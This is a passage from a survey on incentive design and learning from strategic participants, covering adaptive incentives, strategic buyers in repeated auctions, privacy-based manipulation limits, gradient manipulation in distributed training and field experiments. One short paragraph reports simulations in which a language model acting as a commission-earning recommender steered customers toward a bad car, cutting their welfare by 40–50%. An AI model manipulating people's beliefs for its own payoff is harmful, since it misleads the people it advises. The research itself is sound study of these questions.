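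*Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) generalises this to many people whose choices affect one another. It assumes that each person's cost is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. In equilibrium, nobody can gain by slightly changing their own choice, so each person's marginal cost and marginal incentive cancel. Each response therefore gives the learner one linear equation in the unknown weights.

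The learner repeats two steps. First, it adjusts its estimates of the weights slightly to reduce the squared error between its predictions and people's responses. Then it chooses incentives that would make the target behaviour an equilibrium if the estimates were right.

Without noise, the estimates approach the true weights exponentially fast if the adjustments are small enough, the data stay bounded, and the responses keep providing information about every weight. Control theorists call the last condition *persistence of excitation*. A learner who offered £10 forever would violate it, because the worker would supply 2 hours every week and the learner could never separate θ₁ from θ₂. The usual definition requires only that a run of responses, taken together, be informative about all of a person's weights. Ratliff and Fiez require this of every single response, which is possible only if there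 is one unknown weight per person.

Once the estimates are close, the incentives create an equilibrium near the target, but if there are several equilibria, people may settle on another one. In a simulated game between two players who each wanted to be near a fixed point but far from each other, the responses stopped being informative, and the estimate for one player apparently never converged. Penalising large incentives solved this but also created a second stable equilibrium away from the target.

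In another simulation, a regulator steered two firms' prices. The prices reached their targets almost immediately, but the estimates took much longer to converge because steady prices provide little information for estimation. Ratliff and Fiez prove that when the data are noisy, the average squared prediction error falls to the variance of the noise, but they do not establish whether the estimates converge to the true values.

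### Probing less and less

To keep people's responses informative, persistent excitation requires the learner to keep offering incentives it believes are wrong, which conflicts with its other goal. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang showed in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (April 2026) that occasional probing is enough when people's choices don't affect one another. Their June paper, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, extends the result to people whose choices do affect one another and improves the rate.

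The learner tracks how much information its data contain about the least certain combination of weights. The estimates converge if this amount grows faster than log *t*, where *t* is the number of rounds. Whenever it falls below a rising threshold such as √*t* × log *t*, the learner offers a random incentive. Otherwise the learner acts on its current estimates. It ignores responses at the limit of what people can do, since someone who already works the maximum hours won't react to a higher rate.

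Ignoring constants, the learner spends 46% of the first 100 rounds probing, 9% of the first 10,000 and 1.4% of the first million. Its regret, which the June paper measures by the squared shortfall from the best outcome, grows no faster than √*t* × log *t*. Less probing would reduce the loss from the random incentives but worsen the estimates used in all the other rounds. The proof assumes people respond exactly as the model predicts and that the only noise is in the record of the incentives.

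Choices can also have effects that outlast the round, as when factories pollute a shared lake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, divide time into seasons. Within a season, people consider how their actions change the shared environment. The learner announces taxes and subsidies for the whole season, adding random variations that shrink over time, and then updates its estimates from noisy observations. Average regret and the average gap between taxes and subsidies both approach zero over time. The results require that the learner know how actions affect the environment and that people treat each season separately.

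### When a participant distorts the evidence

A participant who knows how the learner updates its estimates may act differently to influence them. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, work out how much damage this can do. The learner contributes *u*, the participant contributes *v*, and only the participant knows the parameter ζ. Their costs are

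learner: (ζ − *u* − *v*)² + 2*u*² + β*v*²

participant: (ζ − *u* − *v*)² + *v*².

We can think of ζ as an amount of work that the learner and the participant share. Both dislike doing the work and leaving it undone. The learner announces how its contribution will depend on the participant's contribution, *v*. With β = 1.5, it contributes a third of the difference between its estimate of ζ and *v*. If the estimate is right, the participant's best response is exactly what the learner wants. But if the learner believed the job was three times its real size, the participant could do nothing and the learner would do it all. The participant therefore has a reason to work harder than necessary now, to make the job look bigger later.

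The researchers limit this by a budget *C*, which caps the expected total of the squared deviations from the participant's best short-term response, up to a constant. Over *T* rounds, the learner's worst-case regret is then of order

max{log *T*, min{*C*, *T*}}.

Over 10,000 rounds, log *T* is about 9. Ignoring constants, a budget of 5 does no more harm than noise, a budget of 100 raises the regret to 100, and a budget of 10,000 causes a loss that does not shrink over time. The logarithm appears because the squared error of an average falls like 1/*t*, and these errors add up to about log *T*. The budget matters because a learner who could tell two similar participants apart would give one of them a reason to imitate the other.

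No estimation method can improve on this rate, and a simple one achieves it. The learner corrects all past observations for the effect of its own earlier estimates, averages them, and keeps the average within the possible range. The learner doesn't need to know the budget. This finding covers one participant and a fixed incentive formula, so a different formula might do better.

Manipulation can even help a learner that uses a poor method. In one example, the learner relies only on the latest observation and estimates ζ at 46% of its true value on average. A participant with a small budget raises that average to 48%, which lowers the learner's regret by about 0.3%. A participant with a budget about 30 times larger raises the regret by about 6%.

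### Steering public beliefs

The learner can also control what people know. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), a recommendation system advises a series of diners about a restaurant that is either good or bad. Each diner gets a private signal and sees what earlier diners chose. The state is the public belief that the restaurant is good, and the control is the accuracy of the next diner's signal, which costs money to change. The system has no more information than the public and cannot give false information.

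Suppose the public belief is 80% and signals are right 70% of the time. After a bad signal, a diner still thinks there is a 63% chance that the restaurant is good, so they go anyway. Later diners learn nothing from this choice, so the public belief stays at 80% and everyone after them does the same. If signals were right 80% of the time, a bad signal would lower the diner's belief to 50%. If diners follow their signal when undecided, later diners could then learn from the choice.

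Arghal and colleagues solve the Bellman equation for a system whose goal is to help diners choose well. When the public belief is near 50%, the system provides a perfect signal if that isn't too expensive. When the belief is stronger, it pays for just enough accuracy for the diner's choice to reveal the signal. When the belief is very strong, it spends nothing. A system that didn't account for later diners would stop investing sooner.

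A system that earns a commission from the restaurant behaves differently. If the public belief is slightly below the usual accuracy of the signals, the system may pay to make them less accurate, so that diners ignore their signals and go to the restaurant. If the belief is unfavourable, the system may pay to make the signals more accurate for the chance of a favourable one.

The researchers also ran simulations in which language models played the system and the customers, who were deciding whether to buy a car. When the car was bad and the system wanted to sell it, customers' welfare fell by 40–50%.

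### When the model of behaviour is wrong

The simulated customers didn't follow Bayes' rule. They reacted too little to signals that confirmed what they believed and too much to signals that contradicted it. The policy that was optimal for Bayesian customers performed worse with these customers. The language model that played the system chose similar policies but kept investing when beliefs were stronger, which suited customers who could still change their minds. The study had no human participants.

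Vasileiou and colleagues allow for some model error by assuming that people respond to the announced incentive plus a random disturbance. Ordinary regression is then biased, because the disturbance also affects the responses the learner uses to explain behaviour. The learner can correct this bias by offering the same incentive three times. It combines responses from different trials, whose disturbances are independent, and uses the third to decide whether the data are informative. This preserves the earlier rates if the disturbances are bounded and average zero. It would not correct a model error that is the same every time.

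Ratliff and colleagues point out that many machine learning methods need no model of behaviour, but their guarantees have to cover people who are completely random or completely hostile. Real people are neither, so these methods need more observations than a learner can usually collect. A wrong model can also work well enough. In some of Ratliff and Fiez's pricing simulations, the regulator used the wrong functions to describe the firms and still steered their prices to the targets, although the theorems don't cover this case.

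*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adjusts incentives without estimating people's preferences. The learner moves each person's incentive towards their *externality*, which is the difference between the marginal cost of their action to them and to the whole system. If an extra car delays other drivers by £3 worth of time, the toll moves towards £3, whatever the driver's reasons for the trip. If the incentives settle, the resulting equilibrium is the best outcome for the group, regardless of how people learn. The paper gives conditions under which they settle, including for traffic routing. The learner must be able to measure the externality and must change the incentives more slowly than people adapt to them.

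## Participants who act now to change what the model does later

Most of the methods so far assume that people respond to the current rule and ignore how their response will change later rules. This assumption is reasonable for someone who applies for one loan. But an advertiser may buy thousands of slots a day from the same website. If the site learns its prices from past sales, the advertiser has a reason to refuse a good price now to get a better one later. Researchers call people who plan ahead like this *non-myopic*.

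### When refusing a bargain pays

Suppose a site sells one advertising slot a week for two weeks. A slot is worth either £10 or £4 to the buyer, with equal odds, and the site doesn't know which. It charges £6 in the first week. If the buyer accepts, the site infers that the slot is worth £10 and charges that in the second week. If the buyer refuses, it charges £4. Each week's sale is strategyproof on its own, because a buyer who faces a fixed price does best to accept whenever the slot is worth at least that much. (Assume that buyers also accept when they only break even.)

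If a buyer with the higher value answers honestly, they gain £4 in the first week and nothing in the second. If they refuse, they gain nothing in the first week and £6 in the second. The better choice depends on the buyer's discount factor γ, which is what £1 next week is worth today.

| γ | Total gain from accepting £6 | Total gain from refusing | Highest first price this buyer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
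| 0.5 | £4 | £3.00 | £7.00 |
| 0.8 | £4 | £4.80 | £5.20 |
| 1 | £4 | £6.00 | £4.00 |

The buyer gains by refusing if γ is above 2/3. The site can prevent this by lowering its first price, but it would earn more by charging £10 in both weeks and learning nothing. If γ is 1, the first price has to be £4, which buyers with the lower value accept too, so the site can't tell them apart. More weeks make the problem worse. If the first answer fixed the price for every later week, the buyer would gain by refusing at any γ above 0.4.

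### Comparing the seller with one who faces an honest buyer

Ordinary regret doesn't capture the revenue a seller loses when a buyer refuses prices now to get lower ones later. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a buyer who refuses every price above a few pence. A standard learning algorithm soon charges a few pence, and its regret is low because, given those refusals, no higher price would have sold anything. The paper therefore uses *strategic regret*, a form of Stackelberg regret that compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

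They also assume that only the buyer discounts the future. For example, a film's advertiser gains almost nothing from an advertisement shown long after the release, while the website selling the space can wait for its money. The buyer's *horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the buyer. It is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

Their simplest algorithm starts at the highest possible price and cuts it slightly after each refusal. With 10,000 rounds, each cut is about 1%. Suppose the price starts at £1 and the slot is always worth 80p. An honest buyer accepts once the price falls to 80p. A buyer with a horizon of 10 keeps refusing until about 73p, when another 1% cut is no longer worth missing a round. A buyer with a horizon of 100 keeps refusing until about 40p. The algorithm's regret over *T* rounds is at most of order horizon × √*T*.

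*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no algorithm in a broad family of such falling-price rules can achieve regret below the order of √*T*. It also gives a different algorithm that deters buyers from refusing prices below their value. This algorithm's regret is within a factor of about log *T* of the lowest possible.

### Delaying the response

If the learner waits before using an answer, a lie pays off only later, when the participant cares less. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. Suppose nobody can gain more than £1 in a round. If the learner ignores each answer for *D* rounds, everything the answer can influence is worth at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) to the participant today. To keep this below a small amount ε, it is enough to set

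*D* = horizon × log(horizon/ε), rounded up.

For a horizon of 10 and a maximum gain of 1p, the delay is 70 rounds. For a horizon of 100, it is 922.

Participants may still give answers that lower their payoff by up to ε, so the learner needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors. For a buyer whose value never changes, Haghtalab and colleagues use a cautious binary search. The seller first offers 50p, halfway between zero and £1. If the horizon is 10, the seller then waits 37 rounds before using the answer. A buyer with a value of 80p would lose 30p by refusing, and everything after the wait is worth at most 20p today, so the buyer accepts. The seller concludes only that the value is above 25p, which leaves a margin for lies that cost less than 25p. The seller then repeats the process with a narrower range and a longer wait.

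During each wait, the seller charges a price that it knows the buyer will accept. That price starts at zero, so the first 37 slots are free. Later waits are longer but cost the seller less per round, because the safe price approaches the true value. Total regret is of order log *T* + horizon × log(horizon), so a patient buyer costs the seller a lot at the start but hardly affects how regret grows afterwards.

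For other problems, the crudest way to add a delay is to run *D* copies of an algorithm in rotation, each learning only from its own rounds. If the original algorithm's regret grows like √*T*, using 70 copies multiplies it by about eight. If the regret grows like *T* to the power 3/4, as in the algorithm Haghtalab and colleagues use for people who repeatedly change their features, 70 copies multiply it by about three.

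When the buyer's value varies randomly from round to round, the seller can avoid most of this by continuing to try every price that might still be the best, and dropping the poor ones as the delayed results arrive. Under some conditions on demand, regret is then of order √*T* + horizon, ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds and a horizon of 100, that is 1,000 + 100.

The search also requires the learner to know how patient people are. A learner that doesn't know can instead run several versions of the search, with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each version produces a range that should contain the answer, though a patient participant can make the ranges from versions with short delays wrong. The learner starts with the range from the version with the longest delay and narrows it using the others, stopping when one contradicts the rest. For a buyer with a fixed value, this multiplies the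 regret by roughly log *T*.

### Limiting each person's influence

The store manager's lie in the introduction raised the average of five estimates by 12 coats. With 1,000 estimates, it would raise the average by 0.06. But if the manager loses nothing by lying, he or she can write a much larger number. *Incentive-Aware Learning for Large Markets* (2018) therefore assumes that each participant is a small part of the market and that participants lose something by manipulating the data. Under these assumptions, the learner can get close to the best possible result. In auctions, the seller can drop the second assumption by changing the rules slightly so that bidders lose something by bidding falsely.

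*Differential privacy*, a standard for protecting personal data, makes "small influence" precise. An algorithm is η-differentially private if changing one entry in its data changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^η. If η is 0.001, one false entry can make any outcome at most about 0.1% more likely. Someone whose later gains cannot exceed £100 can then expect to gain no more than about 10p from the lie, provided the rest of the data stay the same.

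In repeated sales, a false bid changes the next price, which changes the next bids, so one lie alters many entries in the data. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, point out this problem and solve it by adding noise to the seller's internal records. The seller keeps totals for overlapping blocks of days. The total for the first 14 days, for example, combines the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Over 10,000 days, each bid enters at most 14 blocks, so moderate noise in each block is enough to hide it. Later prices depend on the bid only through these noisy totals, so the noise limits all of the bid's later effects at once.

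The seller must also make lying costly, so with probability α it ignores what it has learned and picks a price at random. Suppose α is 0.1 and the possible prices run from 0 to £1 in steps of 10p. A bidder who understates their value by more than 20p then loses at least 10p whenever the random price is one step above the bid. This happens 0.9% of the time, so the average loss is about 0.09p. The noise has to be large enough to keep the future gain from lying below this loss.

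As a result, learning is slow. Regret grows roughly like *T* to the power 3/4 instead of √*T*, and bids can still differ from the true values by up to 2α. To reduce the average loss to α per sale, the seller needs about τ/α⁴ sales, where τ is the largest number of sales any one bidder takes part in. If α is 0.1 and τ is 10, that is 100,000 sales, compared with about 100 for a √*T* algorithm with honest bidders (ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases).

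*Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) makes honesty an exact equilibrium and needs a weaker kind of privacy. The learner chooses among rules that make honesty the best strategy in a single round. In each round, it randomly uses either the rule chosen by the Hedge algorithm or a rule that punishes any false report. Hedge is the algorithm from the navigation example, but here it gives weight to rules instead of drivers.

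Hedge's choice in any single round is already differentially private, because one report changes a rule's weight only slightly. The full sequence of choices may not be, but Huh and Kandasamy prove, by working backwards from the last round, that honesty is still best. In the last round, there are no later choices to influence, so participants do best by being honest. In the second-to-last round, a lie changes only one entry in the data, because everyone will be honest afterwards, and the punishment outweighs the small gain. The same argument then applies to each earlier round.

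The regret is of order *T* to the power (1 + *h*)/2, where *h* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far ahead participants look. Over a million rounds, this is 1,000 if *h* is 0 and about 32,000 if *h* is 0.5. These figures leave out a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules and also grows as the punishment gets weaker. The method works without payments, for example when a town chooses where to build facilities, but the learner has to find a suitable punishing rule for each problem.

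### Charging for influence

Organisations that train a model together can influence it at every step. In *distributed gradient descent*, each one keeps its own copy of the model, averages it with its neighbours' copies, and then adjusts the result in the direction that best fits its own data (the *gradient*). An organisation that exaggerates its gradient pulls the shared model towards its own data.

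Suppose five hospitals want to estimate the average of their five local means, which are 20 for one hospital and 10 for the others. The right answer is 12. If the first hospital multiplies its gradients by 6, it counts as six hospitals, and the estimate settles at (6 × 20 + 4 × 10)/10 = 16. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, introduce a payment that discourages this and needs no central server. After each step, every pair of neighbours compares how abruptly their models changed course, measured by

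(new model − 2 × current model + previous model)².

The hospital with the larger figure pays the other a multiple of the difference. Suppose each model has a single parameter. If the first hospital's parameter moves from 10 to 11 to 12, its figure is 0. If the second's moves from 10 to 11 to 14, its figure is 4. At £1 per unit, the second hospital pays the first £4. Both can check the amount because neighbours already see each other's models, and the payments always balance.

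The learner takes smaller steps and raises the price per unit over time. Chen and Wang prove that the largest worthwhile exaggeration then shrinks to zero, and that a participant's total gain from lying stays below a fixed limit even if training never ends. The model still converges to the right answer. If each participant's loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl), the squared error falls like 1/*T*^*v*, where *v* is between 1/2 and 2/3. Cutting the squared error tenfold therefore takes more than 30 times as many steps. If the gradients were honest, the learner could choose step sizes that need only ten times as many.

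Limiting the gain from lying more tightly requires higher payments. Honest participants can also owe money when unusual data make their models change course more abruptly than a neighbour's. These payments shrink to zero over time, but they could put some organisations off joining. The theory covers only participants who exaggerate their gradients or add noise to them, and Chen and Wang note that a saboteur could send tiny gradients and even get paid for it. In their tests on handwriting and text data, two of five simulated participants manipulated their gradients, and sufficiently high payments made honesty their best choice.

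### Patient participants, extra accounts and coalitions

Delay does not help a seller against a buyer who values next year's money as much as today's. Amin and colleagues prove that, with prices between zero and £1, every pricing algorithm has some buyer against whom its regret is at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon in pounds. If the buyer is as patient as the seller, the horizon is *T*, so the average loss never disappears. Such a buyer can treat the whole series of sales as one purchase and imitate someone with a lower value throughout. A seller who set prices at random would get honest answers and learn exactly what buyers will pay, but using that knowledge to set prices would give buyers a reason to lie again.

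Limiting influence can still work with patient people if each of them takes part only rarely. It works less well when one person can open many accounts. If someone uses 100 accounts for ten sales each, τ rises from 10 to 1,000, and the seller in the example needs ten million sales instead of 100,000. The privacy limit also weakens. If one false entry can change the probability of an outcome by 0.1%, 100 can change it by 10%. The method of Huang and colleagues also requires that bidders not see what happens in sales they don't take part in, which is hard to ensure if they have several accounts or share information.

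A delay protects better against extra accounts. Its guarantee depends on the combined value today of all later rounds, so the number of accounts a person uses doesn't matter as long as their total possible gain per round stays the same. The same is true of a coalition that is as impatient as its members.

Charges between neighbours are easier to evade. If one organisation controls two adjacent participants in a ring, the payments between them cancel out, and each has only one outside neighbour left to pay. Two separate organisations could get the same result by agreeing to refund each other. The guarantees of Chen and Wang, and of Huh and Kandasamy, cover only the case where one participant lies and everyone else is honest, so they don't rule out such agreements.

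## How people behave when these methods are tried

The guarantees so far assume that people work out what is best for them and then do it. Experiments with real people only partly support this. People respond to the rules, but they also misunderstand them, tire of them, or have no firm answer to give.

### Signs that people game the rules

The Zara managers who inflated their shipment requests had little to stop them. The company set no limit on quantities, and total requests could easily exceed the supply, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'*. Zara later used mathematical models to decide what to ship to its 1,500 stores. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* estimates from a controlled field experiment that the new process raised sales by 3–4%. That figure covers every improvement in the process,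 so it doesn't show how much the inflated requests had reduced sales.

Lenders that score people by how they use their phones have a similar problem. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

### Least squares in the laboratory

In *Strategic behavior in regressions*, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) gave each participant a private value to report to an authority. The authority fitted a line to the reports and used it to predict everyone's true value. Each participant wanted their own prediction to be accurate. Participants misreported more under least squares than under the resistant line, which is strategyproof, and only the resistant line gave unbiased estimates.

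Participants also earned significantly less under least squares. When everyone pulls the line towards their own value, the predictions get worse for the group. The strategyproof rule therefore helped both the authority and the people supplying the data. The experiment doesn't show whether people would be as honest under the newer leverage-weighted rule, which is harder to explain.

### Paying for better answers

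In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that online workers completed more tasks when each task paid more, but their work was no more accurate. This fits the coat example, where raising the fee didn't help. Tying pay to accuracy should work better in theory, but the performance bonus in the emissions study described earlier had no consistent effect.

The evidence on peer prediction is mixed. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had people play a repeated online game with peer prediction payments. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players without such payments were consistently honest. The payments can therefore make answers less honest when honesty takes no extra effort. Repeated play probably made coordination easier than it would be for labellers who never meet the same partner twice.

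The Bayesian truth serum did better in a 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who asked more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful the truth serum scored their answers to be. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The psychologists had to trust the claim about the scoring, so the survey tests whether people respond to a promise to reward honesty more than whether they respond to the formula.

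Faltings considers the lack of empirical evaluation the field's main weakness. He lists a few successes besides the ESP game. The peer truth serum has worked for labelling data, and its later version improved the grades that students gave one another. Another peer method did about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, at predicting which scientific findings would replicate. He also cites a proof that certain learning algorithms lead to honest reporting under correlated agreement, though the players in Gao's game, which used a different payment rule, learned to report dishonestly.

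### A scoring rule tested on phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran what they believe is the first field test of a scoring rule trained to anticipate manipulation. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 aspects of phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid people each week according to how they used their phones.

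They first measured how hard each behaviour is to fake. In some weeks, the app offered a random reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their model assumes that changing a behaviour by *x* costs

*c* × *x*²/2,

so a reward of β per action produces β/*c* extra actions. They estimated *c* at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, with rewards in cents. A reward of one cent therefore buys about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

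People at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it twice as easy to fake as those at the 10th. The learner therefore couldn't correct for faking by subtracting the same amount from everyone, and a high score could mean either a high income or skill at gaming the app. The robust method chooses the weights that should predict best after people have responded to them. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent and added 0.6 cents for each call. The robust rule cut the deduction to 0.1 cents, added a similar deduction for evening texts, and left the weight on calls almost unchanged.

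In the final weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like a high earner, an intelligent person or some other type of person. The researchers randomly assigned the standard or the robust rule, and either hid the rule or showed it with an earnings calculator. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the types.

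| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, no reward for faking | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction if people see the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Revealing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Revealing the robust rule led to an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule, so a lender that has to disclose its rule would lose much less accuracy by using the robust one.

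The model was nearly right about the robust rule but greatly overestimated how much gaming would damage the standard one. People gamed the standard rule less, or less effectively, than they would have if they had calculated perfectly. They also had to see the rule to game it. When people knew only the target, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when they saw the rule, although few of these changes were statistically clear on their own. Björkegren and colleagues report in an online appendix that focus group participants struggled with decimals, so the app offered "3 shillings per 10 texts" instead of 0.3 per text.

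Payments averaged only about $4 a week, and people might try harder to get a real loan. Each rule used at most three behaviours, and phone use predicted income and intelligence only weakly. A lender would also have to remeasure the costs of faking if, for example, the price of calls changed.

Asking people to predict how others will respond may be a cheaper way to estimate those costs. The researchers had 171 people guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, and the guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses achieved about 80% of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

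### Office lights and thermostats

In *smartSDH*, Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues (2020) used a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism to set the lights in a shared university office. For five months, 27 people chose among three levels of brightness and stated how many points an hour they would give up to avoid the other two, up to 100 each. The system picked the level that the people present had stated the fewest total points to avoid. It then gave each person 100 points for every participant, minus the points that the others had stated to avoid that level.

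Suppose Ann would pay 60 points to avoid dim lights, and two colleagues would each pay 20 to avoid bright ones. Bright lights cost the group 40 and dim lights 60, so the lights are bright. Each colleague receives 300 − 20 = 280 points, or 260 after subtracting their own discomfort. If one of them claims a cost of 50 instead of 20, the lights go dim, but that colleague receives only 300 − 60 = 240 points.

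Satisfaction with the lighting fell from 3.44 out of 5 in the first seven weeks to 2.94 in the next eight, and stayed there, although in theory everyone should have been at least as well off as without the system. Satisfaction with the rewards fell from 3.57 to 3.16 and recovered only slightly. Some people said they were too busy to keep reporting their preferences. The model includes the discomfort of the wrong lighting but not the bother of voting on it. Predicting preferences from the weather could not easily have replaced this reporting, because the correlations were weak.

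The prizes may also have weakened the incentive to be honest. Points gave people chances in a lottery for gift cards, so a person's chance of winning depended on their share of all the points. In the example, a colleague who claimed a cost of 30 instead of 20 would leave the lights bright and keep all 280 points, while Ann and the other colleague would each lose 10. The mechanism is strategyproof only if people care about their own points and not about other people's.

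The lights used 35% less energy than they would have at full brightness. However, two of the three settings were dimmer than full brightness, so almost any way of choosing would have saved energy. The study also had no comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the mechanism from the novelty wearing off.

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* found a similar gap between theory and behaviour with smart thermostats rather than a payment rule. In two field experiments, 18 months of data showed little evidence that the thermostats changed households' energy use. Engineers had predicted savings by assuming that people would comply perfectly, but the way people used the thermostats reduced the savings.

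### Lying when honesty is the best choice

Some people misreport even though they can't gain by it. Much of the evidence comes from *matching mechanisms*, which assign pupils to schools or doctors to hospitals based on ranked lists. In one of these, *deferred acceptance*, pupils apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, where they compete on equal terms with earlier applicants. An ambitious first choice therefore doesn't hurt a pupil's chances at other schools, and pupils can never do better than by ranking schools honestly.

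People in laboratory experiments often hide their true ranking even when honesty is their best strategy. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, review possible reasons. People may not realise that honesty is best, may distrust the mechanism, or may find it too complicated. Recent experiments also found high rates of honesty under a modified version of deferred acceptance that is not strategyproof. A proof that honesty is optimal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honest reports.

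Hoshino and colleagues then tested language models in place of people. The models reported honestly much more often than human participants had in comparable experiments, but they too were sometimes no more honest under a strategyproof rule than under the modified one. If people start delegating their reports to AI agents, learners will have to test their mechanisms on those agents as well.

A clearer explanation can correct false reports that come from confusion, but people who profit from lying will continue until the rule changes. Experience may not teach people that honesty earns them more, because some peer prediction payments are so noisy that the difference would be hard to notice. Taking the median of the reports limits the effect of an extreme report, whatever the reason for it.

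### Labels with no settled view behind them

Models of strategic labellers assume that each person has a true preference and either reports or misstates it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels come from people who have no such preference. Surveys have long had this problem, and answers change greatly when people are allowed to say "I don't know".

Two datasets used in research on human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, contain pairs of very similar items that the same person rated on a 100-point scale. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of various requests in PluriHarms. The two scores differed by at least 15 points for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request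 for much the same thing.

These inconsistencies don't fully cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Dropping highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the requests, so a company that trained a model on these verdicts would get noticeably different data depending on which annotators it kept.

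The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the 13-point gap. Some majorities would also flip if the learner dropped annotators at random. The PluriHarms comparison relies on only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers themselves judged whether the requests in each pair were equivalent. It is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent people produces a better model.

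Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention, which paying for effort could reduce, does not seem to fully explain them. Personal characteristics also explained little of the variation. Inconsistent choices can still be informative, since a learner could reasonably treat someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when people are weighing real considerations, but not when they are reacting to the wording or have no view at all.

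Incentives can make it harder to see when people have no real opinion about the items they label. A bonus for consistency would encourage them to remember their earlier answers, and a bonus for agreement would encourage them to guess the popular one. Either could make the labels look more reliable than they are. Repeating a few items in different words, without paying for consistency, would be a better check. It would still miss differences between people who each interpret "helpful" consistently, for example one as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

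### Methods tested only on simulated participants

Many of the methods in earlier sections have been tested by their designers only with a program playing the participants, often on real data.

| Method | What was real | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel tasks | Survey and protein data | Annotators' effort and labels |
| Pay scale set by reinforcement learning | Labels used to test the inference method | Workers' responses to pay |
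| Shapley-value payments for datasets | Medical and power plant data | Participants' tricks |
| Proportional alternative to RLHF | 1,297 people's film rankings | Comparisons and lies |
| Charges for influence over a shared language model | Fine-tuned language models | Customers and their reports |
| Payments between organisations that train a model together | Handwriting and text data | Manipulated gradients |
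| Classification that allows for improvement | Census and other records | People's responses and new outcomes |

Only proofs support the pessimistic median for RLHF. Tests of the other methods show that the calculations work and how much a learner could gain if people behaved as the model assumes. Sentinel tasks would be among the easiest methods to try on real people, because a company could randomly choose which annotators to pay with sentinel bonuses and which to pay a flat fee, then compare how many of the AI's mistakes each group catches.
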